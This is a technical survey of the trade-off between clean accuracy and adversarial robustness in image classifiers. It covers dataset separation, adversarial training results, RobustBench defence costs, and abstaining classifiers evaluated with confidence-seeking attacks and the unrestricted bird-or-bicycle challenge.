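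The construction by Tsipras et al. has a milder form of this problem. The attack does not change an input's true class, but it makes the input look like an ordinary one from the other class. Both arguments therefore apply to real images only if a change within the tolerance can have the same effect on them.

### How far apart real pictures are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested whether real classes come that close. For each picture, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

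| Dataset | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Usual tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. (Risse and colleagues reported somewhat larger distances for the digits and CIFAR-10.) In every dataset, the closest pair is at least three times the tolerance apart.

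Yang and his co-authors proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when such a gap separates the classes. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier picks whichever class has the nearest member. After a change of up to $r$, an input is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so the classifier still picks the right class. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual tolerance. Yang and his co-authors conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

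The distances are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, because a finite sample can be well separated even when the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the construction with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair from different classes would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the tolerance of 0.06. The distance is this large because any two inputs differ by random noise in every weak feature, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of these differences. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on new inputs from the same source. The theorem requires the gap to hold for every input that could occur, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a dataset can't establish this.

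The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the classifier. The nearest-member rule requires every possible picture in each class. With only the training pictures, a new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any of a cat.

In the same paper's experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of its training pictures, and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test pictures, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust on pictures it had trained on, but it did much worse on new ones. An ordinary network's clean accuracy fell much less, from 100% on training pictures to 93.81% on test pictures, but it got none of the test pictures right under attack.

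Yang and his co-authors then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and with plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered accuracy under attack. Still, the SVHN result shows that at least some of the measured loss comes from how developers train networks, because both figures could not have risen together if the trade-off were unavoidable.

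### Too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain the loss of accuracy without assuming that the two goals conflict. They argue that people don't notice the changes attackers make to pictures, so an accurate and robust classifier already exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

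The main result of Raghunathan and colleagues is that, when examples are scarce, adding altered copies with correct labels can make a learner less accurate on unaltered inputs. Their simplest case predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the correct value is always the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner is trained on one example, (0, 0, 1), whose correct value is 1. Many weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest ones, (0, 0, 1). If it is also trained on the altered copy (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

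The altered copy makes the first weight more accurate and the second less accurate. The net effect on error depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary inputs. If the features are uncorrelated, and the average square is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. For uncorrelated features, the altered copy increases the error whenever the second feature's average square is more than three times the first's. With enough varied examples to determine all three weights, the error disappears.

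The proofs by Raghunathan and her co-authors cover only linear regression without noise, so they can't establish that the results hold for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, though, the researchers found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that the gap could disappear with unlimited data.

Tsipras and his co-authors observed nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when the set was large. Both papers include experiments on CIFAR-10, so the choice of dataset can't fully explain the disagreement, and extrapolating to unlimited data is risky.

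A direct test is to add data, as robust self-training does. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs, then trains a robust classifier on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in the linear setting, this method gives the best possible robust error without raising clean error above that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled pictures, it had lower clean and robust error than adversarial training at every size of labelled set they tried, with the largest gains for the smallest sets. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the method also mostly removes the trade-off in a simple curve-fitting problem.

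The unlabelled data appear to be essential. Yang and colleagues tested a version of robust self-training without them, and its best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 41.75%, with 83.87% clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training performs about the same. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

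### Two theoretical results from 2026

Recent theoretical work estimates how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust, but the answer depends on how accuracy is defined. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, measure a distance instead of an error rate. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with a classifier that has the lowest possible robust error at tolerance ε. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance between the regions of input space that the two classifiers label "plus", which is the farthest that any point in either region lies from the nearest point in the other.

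Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is provably at most $C\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. If $C$ were 1, a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would separate the regions by at most 0.01 with a smooth boundary and 0.1 with corners. The two classes are almost equally likely close to the boundary, so moving the boundary slightly adds very little clean error. In the smooth case, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

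The proof assumes two classes, classifiers that can take any shape, and a clear boundary, meaning that the odds move away from even at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Morris and colleagues describe the construction by Tsipras and colleagues as a limit on linear classifiers, but the Tsipras theorem covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the strong feature in the Tsipras construction takes only two values, while the new theorem requires inputs that vary continuously.

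This reassuring result has little bearing on real image classifiers, because the constant $C$ grows with the number of input values. A second theorem covers finite training sets, but it requires roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{kd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input values and $k$ is between 1.5 and 3. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least 1,000 examples for two input values and at least $10^{4608}$ for a CIFAR-10 picture.

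Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study excess robust error, which is a classifier's robust error minus the lowest possible clean error. They find the smallest excess that a learning method can guarantee for every distribution in a broad family, given $n$ training examples and ℓ2 changes of up to $r$. It is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as $n$ grows, while the second depends on $r$ and remains even if the learner knows the distribution.

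The second term arises when the more likely class switches back and forth over a short stretch of inputs. A classifier that follows the switches is vulnerable to attack at every input within $r$ of one, but ignoring them lowers clean accuracy. A method that maximizes clean accuracy therefore has to follow more of them.

Zhang, Peng and Yang work out a case with one input value and $r = 1/\sqrt{n}$. A method whose clean error approaches the minimum at the best possible rate, $n^{-1/2}$, can only guarantee an excess robust error of order $n^{-1/3}$. Without that requirement, the guarantee improves to $n^{-3/8}$. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, a method that keeps its clean error within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum can only guarantee an excess robust error of 1 point. Allowing clean error to be 0.56 points above the minimum improves that guarantee to 0.56 points.

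The trade-off in this case is mild, and both errors approach the minimum as the data grow. The rates are again of little use for pictures, because under the same assumptions but with 3,072 input values, 50,000 examples would reduce the statistical term by only about 0.5%. A useful theory of image classifiers would need to account for the small part of the space of possible pixel values that real pictures occupy.

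### What the leading defences cost

Papers on defences usually report a robust network's clean accuracy without saying what an undefended network achieves. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the undefended accuracy for comparison with 186 defended networks on RobustBench. As of July 2026, the newest RobustBench entries dated from 2024. The table shows the entry in each category with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

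| Dataset and tolerance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended clean accuracy | Gap in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 12.2 points |

The gap reflects differences in network design and training data as well as the effect of the defence, because the best undefended networks are often of a different kind. Bunzel therefore also compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same design. Where published figures existed for exactly the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 4.0 under ℓ2, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker defences. For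 ImageNet, Bunzel used the original published training recipes for the undefended networks rather than improved ones, so the true loss there may be higher.

For about half of the networks, Bunzel found no accuracy figure for an undefended network of the same design and used one for a related design. At least one of these substitutions looks like a mistake. The leading CIFAR-100 entry appears to be 20.21 points below its undefended counterpart, which implies that the counterpart scored 95.34%. That is exactly the figure given for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, and a similar undefended network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Bunzel's average CIFAR-100 loss of 17.5 points, which includes substitutes, is therefore probably too large. The average of 14.0 points from exact matches is more reliable.

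Whether a defence is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers use the full tolerance and an undefended network gets every attacked input wrong, as Yang and his co-authors found on CIFAR-10. The leading ℓ∞ defence on CIFAR-10 then gives more right answers overall than the best undefended network once attackers alter more than about 7% of inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful and require an answer to every input (allowing a classifier to abstain involves a separate trade-off). If errors under attack do more damage, the defence is worthwhile at a lower rate of attack.

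### More data, larger networks and better training

Clean and robust accuracy have improved together. In 2019, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.43% under a 1,000-step PGD attack. The leading model's clean accuracy is now nearly 9 points higher, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test, is nearly 19 points above TRADES's accuracy under PGD.

The gap in clean accuracy between defended and undefended networks has also narrowed. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that the average clean accuracy of new defended networks rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best undefended accuracy rose from 87.54% to 91.00%. The gap fell from 25 points to under 14. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 12.4 points to 8.1, although it was 6.3 in 2023. These averages depend on which networks researchers submitted each year, so small changes mean little.

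Extra data explains only part of the progress. A 2019 RobustBench entry that used unlabelled images has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10. That is about 3 points above TRADES, even though the entry was tested with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. However, the networks also differ in design. By Bunzel's count, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 entries under ℓ∞ use additional data. On ImageNet only one of 30 does, so most of the improvement there must have come from network design and training.

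The accuracy lost to robust training can depend heavily on whether the network is large enough for the task. According to Morris and her co-authors, Nakkiran argued that robustness conflicts with simplicity, because a robust decision boundary may be too complicated for a simple classifier. An experiment by Yang and colleagues on handwritten digits is consistent with this idea. They trained a smaller and a larger network with TRADES, giving robustness a high weight. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 97.54%, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training. At the tolerance tested, the larger network lost no clean accuracy, reaching 99.59% compared with 99.51% after ordinary training, and its accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 86.01% to 98.73%.

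On ImageNet, the benefit of size is clearer for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench networks on 1,000 pictures at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 4/255. The table shows two families of networks, each with its own training method, and two networks that share the Swin-B design but differ in training:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
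|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT, small | 26 million | 74.5% | 43.1% |
| XCiT, medium | 46 million | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| XCiT, large | 104 million | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 29 million | 73.4% | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 50 million | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B, 2022 training | 88 million | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, 2024 training | 88 million | 79.1% | 53.1% |

Quadrupling the size of XCiT raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points. Clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points, which is too small a change to be sure of because each figure, measured on 1,000 images, has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The smallest ConvNeXt is about as robust as an XCiT more than three times its size. The largest difference is between the two Swin-B networks, which have the same design and number of parameters. The newer training method raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and robust accuracy by 14.3.

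## Committing or abstaining: how wrong confident decisions are counted

Most of the measures so far assume that a classifier answers every input. A developer can instead set a confidence threshold, below which the classifier abstains and, for example, passes the input to a person. Each input then gets a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer.

Suppose the classifier in the two-class example abstains whenever $|x|$ is below 0.5, which corresponds to a calibrated confidence below 98.2%. On unaltered inputs it is right 84.13% of the time, wrong 0.13% of the time, and abstains on the other 15.73%. Its accuracy could reasonably be reported as 84.13% (right answers among all inputs), 99.84% (right answers among those it gives) or 99.87% (inputs without a wrong answer). Its accuracy without the threshold was 97.72%, so the threshold makes it much less accurate by the first measure and more accurate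 by the other two.

### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers who study abstaining classifiers usually report two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{answers given}}$$

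In the example, coverage is 84.27% and selective risk is 0.16%. If a classifier never answers, its selective risk is zero divided by zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that can abstain, leaves this value undefined. Setting it to zero would give such a classifier a perfect score.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. As the example's threshold goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5, coverage falls from 100% to 93.94% to 84.27%, and selective risk falls from 2.28% to 0.66% to 0.16%. The risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. A low selective risk means little without the coverage, because a classifier can achieve it by answering only the easiest inputs. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports selective risk at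 coverages of 80% and 90%.

The area under the curve is a common summary, and it can also show the damage from an attack. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack raised it from 0.30 to 0.80. Like other area measures in this field, it depends on a part of the range that users may not care about. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) mentions a variant that multiplies selective risk by coverage to reduce the influence of very low coverages. This product is the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer.

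*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described a rule for deciding when to abstain, in which the classifier answers only if the probability of the most likely class reaches a threshold. No other rule with the same error rate abstains less often.

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of $d$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, the average penalty for answering is $1 - p$, so the classifier should abstain when $1 - p$ is greater than $d$. In the example, abstaining below 98.2% is best for someone who considers a wrong answer about 56 times as bad as an abstention.

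Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, which a trained network can only estimate. Researchers in selective classification later investigated what a developer can achieve without them. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener laid the field's foundations in 2010 by studying how much coverage a classifier must give up to reach a target accuracy. Later researchers took a trained network and chose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability.

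*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three versions of the problem. The first assigns a penalty to abstention, as above. The second maximises coverage while keeping selective risk within a limit, and the third minimises selective risk while maintaining a minimum coverage.

A threshold chosen on ordinary data does not give the same guarantee for altered inputs. In the example, an attacker can move a plus input from −0.1 to −0.6. The classifier then answers "minus" with 99.2% confidence, which is above the threshold, and the change can't be detected from the value −0.6 alone.

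### The success and failure curve

In *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models* (2018), Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed a curve that relates a classifier's success rate to its failure rate. The success rate is the share of unaltered inputs on which the classifier commits to the right answer, and the failure rate is the share of attacked inputs on which it commits to a wrong one. Each confidence threshold gives one point on the curve. A perfect classifier would reach 100% success with 0% failure.

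In the two-class example with a threshold of $t$, the attacker needs to move a plus input to $-t$ or below. With a tolerance of ε this is possible if the input starts at $\varepsilon - t$ or below, so the failure rate is

$$F(\varepsilon, t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - t - 1}{0.5}\right)$$

This is the robust error from before with ε reduced by $t$. At ε = 0.5, the curve passes through these points:

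| Threshold $t$ | Confidence required | Success rate, unaltered inputs | Failure rate, attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.72% | 15.87% |
| 0.25 | 88.1% | 93.32% | 6.68% |
| 0.50 | 98.2% | 84.13% | 2.28% |
| 0.75 | 99.75% | 69.15% | 0.62% |
| 1.00 | 99.97% | 50.00% | 0.13% |

The first increase in the threshold lowers success by 4.4 points and failure by 9.2 points, while the last lowers success by 19 points and failure by only half a point.

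The failure rate still depends on ε, so an evaluator can also fix the threshold and vary the tolerance. The next table does this for the original classifier and for the narrow one from the earlier comparison:

| ε | Original, always answers | Original, threshold 0.5 | Narrow, always answers | Narrow, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28% | 0.13% | 0.38% | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 6.68% | 0.62% | 3.34% | 0.02% |
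| 0.50 | 15.87% | 2.28% | 15.87% | 0.38% |
| 0.75 | 30.85% | 6.68% | 43.38% | 3.34% |
| 1.00 | 50.00% | 15.87% | 74.75% | 15.87% |
| 1.25 | 69.15% | 30.85% | 93.32% | 43.38% |

At a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers have a success rate of 84.13%, which makes the comparison fair. At ε = 0.75, the original classifier makes fewer errors when both must always answer, but the narrow one makes half as many wrong confident decisions as the original when both may abstain. The threshold shifts each failure curve to the right by 0.5, so their crossing point moves from ε = 0.5 to ε = 1.0.

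Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence that abstains to include a related plot, showing how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold gets stricter. They add that some applications can refuse any noisy input, while others may refuse adversarial examples but must still answer inputs that are merely noisy. A success rate measured only on clean inputs doesn't distinguish these cases. The failure rate also misses some harm, because it treats every abstention under attack as harmless, including those that an attacker forces on inputs the classifier would have answered correctly.

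### Attacks that look for confidence

An attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, such as DeepFool, stops too early against a classifier that can abstain. It would move a plus input from 0.4 to just below zero, where the score is too close to zero for the classifier to answer. With a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.5, an evaluator using this attack would find only the 0.13% of inputs on which the classifier was confidently wrong from the start. The true failure rate is 2.28%, about 17 times as high.

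All of that 2.28% comes from inputs that score below zero, which the classifier would have got wrong without the attack if it had to answer. Most of them had scores too close to zero to clear the threshold, and the attack pushes them past it without flipping any answers. To turn a right confident answer into a wrong confident one, the attacker would have to move the score from 0.5 or above to −0.5 or below, a change of at least 1.0. An attack success rate calculated only over inputs first answered correctly would therefore be zero here.

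Attackers can do the same to real networks. *Disrupting deep uncertainty estimation without harming accuracy* presents an attack that changes a network's confidence but not its accuracy, so measuring accuracy over all inputs can't detect the damage. Under the strongest version, about 20% of the most confident answers from EfficientNet, an image classifier, were wrong.

Running an ordinary attack all the way to the limit doesn't always solve the problem either. PGD with the cross-entropy loss tries to lower the true class's score. With two classes, this is the same as raising the wrong class's score, but with more classes the two goals can conflict. Take a ten-class network and two altered copies of one picture:

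| | True class | Highest wrong class | Loss | Result at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 4.6 | No answer |
| Copy 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.0 | Wrong confident decision |

The attack prefers copy 1 because its loss is higher, even though only copy 2 gets past the threshold.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot designed the MaxConfidence attack for this setting. It runs a targeted attack toward each wrong class to raise that class's score as far as it can, then keeps the altered copy with the highest wrong score. According to *attacks module*, the documentation for the CleverHans software library, MaxConfidence achieves the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5 if its underlying search is optimal. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold. If the highest wrong score that any allowed change can produce is 0.93, the input fails at every threshold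 up to 0.93 and at none above it.

This reasoning fails at thresholds below 0.5 because the wrong class with the highest score may not be the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier gives one altered copy 0.45 for a wrong class and 0.50 for the true class, and gives another copy 0.40 and 0.30 for the same classes. MaxConfidence keeps the first copy because its wrong-class score is higher, but the classifier gets that copy right. At a threshold of 0.35, the second copy would have produced a wrong confident decision.

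A measured failure rate is only a lower bound on the true rate, as is robust error measured by attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, tightens this bound by running several attacks on each input and keeping the most confident wrong answer that any of them finds. AutoAttack also runs several attacks, but doesn't select for confidence in this way. If computing time is limited, an evaluator who knows the confidence threshold can stop attacking inputs that already have a wrong answer above it and use the remaining time on the others.

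Goodfellow demonstrated this on a network for handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.3. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps was stronger than one with 40 steps, and so measured the defence more accurately. Combining the two with random noise was slightly stronger still, and restarting the attacks from several points strengthened them further. Goodfellow recommends judging a defence by the strongest combined curve alone, because showing weaker curves beside it makes the defence look better than it is.

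Counting wrong answers separately above and below the confidence threshold, as *JevBreak* (2026) does for hijacked decisions by AI models, also reveals differences that robust accuracy does not show. Attackers can often fool networks trained with the method in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), but mostly at low confidence. They fool networks from ordinary adversarial training less often, but usually at high confidence. Ordinary adversarial training therefore gives higher robust accuracy but can lead to more wrong confident decisions.

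### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, September 2018) announced a contest whose goal was a classifier that makes no wrong confident decisions. Attackers could change a picture as much as they liked, and they didn't have to start from an existing one. They could photograph a bird, render one in 3D, combine several pictures or use an image generator.

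*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which a classifier had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. The organisers chose this task because people find it very easy and ordinary networks can do it perfectly on unattacked pictures. At least three people would check each picture an attacker submitted, and all had to agree that it definitely showed one class and definitely not the other, so a picture of a bird riding a bicycle didn't count. The object also had to be real, fully visible and large in the picture.

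To stop defenders from entering a classifier that always abstains, the organisers required entries to perform well on a private set of clean pictures. Their paper gives this requirement as 80% accuracy in the main text, but in the contest proposal as perfect accuracy on 80% of the pictures, with abstention allowed on the rest. A classifier that was right on 80% and wrong on 20% would meet the first version but not the second. The second version fits the contest's purpose better, and means a minimum coverage of 80% with a selective risk of zero.

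Attackers would get the classifier's code and weights. One valid picture that the classifier confidently misclassified would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half was for attackers.

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks:

- A grid search over rotations and shifts, which produced 1,000 pictures.
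- SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs and changes the picture within an ℓ∞ limit. It also produced 1,000 pictures.
- The Boundary attack, which sees only the classifier's answers and moves along the decision boundary to find a small ℓ2 change. It produced 100 pictures.

An index of open-source software, in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, reproduces the leaderboard from the project's page. The scores are accuracies at 80% coverage:

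| Entry | Clean | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADES, adapted by Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

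The option to abstain barely helped the undefended networks, which were still wrong on more than nine in ten pictures under SPSA and the Boundary attack. In a separate warm-up on two classes of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network scored 19.6% under SPSA and 0% under the other two attacks, which shows how narrow a defence can be.

For the TRADES entry's task, Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a version of their method that also covers rotations and shifts on 30,000 pictures. When they altered pictures to attack this network, the altered bicycles had obvious bird features, and the altered birds had bicycle features. Human judges in the main contest might well have rejected such pictures as ambiguous, so an attacker would have needed another approach.

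A perfect warm-up score isn't strong evidence of robustness. Brown and his co-authors built a deliberately worthless defence that completely stopped both SPSA and the Boundary attack. It added a little random noise to each picture and replaced the network's scores with 1 for the top class and 0 for the other. The noise kept moving the boundary that the Boundary attack follows, and the rounded scores left SPSA without a gradient to estimate. Rounding also made every answer fully confident, so no confidence threshold could have caught an error. The defence couldn't stop the attack that uses rotations and shifts, because that attack tries them all. The organisers expected other entries to fit the fixed attacks too closely, and planned the main contest partly for this reason.

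The main contest seems never to have started. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's claim to have solved the warm-up and were preparing to launch the main contest. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a record of the project updated in December 2025, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020. So no defence has won the prize or faced the 90-day test.

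### Measuring without a limit on the change

The contest's design shows how much the usual measurement depends on ε. In the two-class example, removing this limit makes the failure rate 100% at every threshold, because the attacker can move any plus input as far below zero as necessary. That figure is meaningless, since a plus input at −3 is indistinguishable from a minus input at −3. When changes can be this large, the original label may no longer apply, so a person has to look at the altered picture and decide what it shows.

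Human judges would also notice when a change alters a picture's true class, which can happen even when the size of the change is limited. But judging is slow and expensive, so the contest would have let each team submit at most ten pictures a day. Judging also leaves ambiguous pictures out of the measure, although real systems receive them and might be confidently wrong about them.

Brown and his co-authors calculated what share of all possible pictures an ordinary ℓ∞ limit covers. They took 40,152 ImageNet test pictures, each 229 pixels square, and allowed each pixel to take up to 32 of its 256 values. Their formula gives about one in $10^{47354}$, although they print one in $10^{4494}$. Either number exaggerates what an attacker gains from having no limit, because nearly all possible pictures are noise that no judge would accept as a bird or a bicycle. A more practical argument against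 the limit is that rotating a picture of a bird slightly can change almost every pixel by a large amount, even though everyone can still see the bird.

Dropping the limit also replaces a rate with a yes-or-no result. Robust error is an average over a test set, so a classifier with fewer weak points gets a better score. In the contest, a classifier would lose whether it had one weak point or a million. Even errors on unaltered pictures would count. If a classifier were confidently wrong on one in a million ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, someone who ran three million of them through a private copy would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

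Defences can be partly graded by how long they survive, but that time also depends on how many people attack them, how skilled the attackers are and how much the prize is worth. As with any failed attack, 90 days without a break wouldn't prove that no harmful picture exists.

The rules also did not penalise abstention outside the private set of clean pictures. A defence could have won by answering correctly on typical photographs and abstaining on everything else, including a clear picture of a bird in an unusual pose. Brown and his co-authors accepted this, and stated that a defence could abstain on every adversarial input.

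## What abstaining costs under attack

The contest's rules penalised a defence for abstaining on clean pictures but not on altered ones. Much of the research on abstaining classifiers scores abstentions the same way. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) defines two measures that follow this convention. Nominal error is the share of clean inputs on which the classifier is wrong or abstains. Adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs on which it gives a wrong answer, so abstaining there is not an error. On the success and failure curve, nominal error is 100% minus the success rate, and adversarial error is the failure rate.

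In the two-class example at ε = 0.5, a classifier that always answers has a nominal error of 2.28% and an adversarial error of 15.87%. If it abstains whenever $|x|$ is below 0.5, its nominal error rises to 15.87% and its adversarial error falls to 2.28%.

Al Makdah and his co-authors reason that abstaining is better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one. They count an abstention as a failure on a clean input and a success on an attacked one. Under these definitions, neither always abstaining nor never abstaining is best on both kinds of input. They add that other definitions are possible, and the choice of definition matters a great deal.

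### The trade-off theorem

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that widening the region in which a classifier abstains, without moving the decision boundary, raises nominal error and lowers adversarial error. The new region contains the old one, so the output changes only for inputs in the added part, where the classifier used to assign a label and now abstains.

Call the added part $\Delta_0$ where the classifier used to answer class 0, and $\Delta_1$ where it used to answer class 1. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of the two classes, $f_0$ and $f_1$ the densities of their clean inputs, and $\tilde f_0$ and $\tilde f_1$ the densities after the attack. The two errors change by

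$$\text{nominal:}\quad +\,p_0\int_{\Delta_0} f_0\,dx + p_1\int_{\Delta_1} f_1\,dx$$

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad -\,p_0\int_{\Delta_1} \tilde f_0\,dx - p_1\int_{\Delta_0} \tilde f_1\,dx$$

The first line is the share of clean inputs on which a right answer became an abstention, and the second is the share of attacked inputs on which a wrong answer did. The printed proof swaps the two regions in the second line, but this doesn't affect the sign. In the example, widening the margin from 0.25 to 0.5 turns right answers into abstentions on 9.2% of clean inputs and wrong answers into abstentions on 4.4% of attacked ones.

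Almost all of this follows from the definitions. An abstention always counts as an error in the first measure and never in the second, so replacing an answer with an abstention can't lower the first or raise the second. This is true however the classifier works, even if the abstention region is drawn at random. The proof treats the attacked inputs as fixed, but the direction of the change is the same for an attacker who adapts, because any altered copy that gets a wrong answer with the wider region would also get one with the narrower region.

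In the theorem, both errors change, but the definitions alone don't guarantee this. The part added to the abstention region must contain some clean inputs and some successful attacks. If a region contained attacked inputs and no clean ones, abstaining there would reduce adversarial error without increasing clean error. People who build detectors for adversarial examples are looking for such a region.

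The theorem also doesn't give the rate at which one error trades off against the other, which a developer would want to know. For inputs with a single value, Al Makdah and colleagues show that at every edge of the best region, a small increase in nominal error must bring the same reduction in adversarial error. They apply this condition to two exponential distributions, where nominal error runs from 31% with no abstention to 100% when the classifier always abstains. The best region beats an arbitrary one everywhere between those extremes, but finding it requires knowing how the attack will change the distributions.

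### Moving the boundary instead

Robust training usually moves the decision boundary, which lowers clean accuracy by adding wrong answers. Widening the abstention region around a fixed boundary lowers it by adding abstentions, and can only reduce the number of wrong answers on clean inputs. Two classifiers can therefore have the same nominal and adversarial errors even though one always answers and the other often abstains. In the example with a margin of 0.5, abstentions make up almost all of the 15.87% nominal error, and the classifier gives wrong answers on only 0.13% of clean inputs.

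Moving the cut-off does not always trade one kind of error for another. In the example, moving it from 0 to 0.25 raises both the clean error, from 2.28% to 3.65%, and the robust error, from 15.87% to 18.77%. Abstaining still offers a trade-off, because it can lower the adversarial error to any level.

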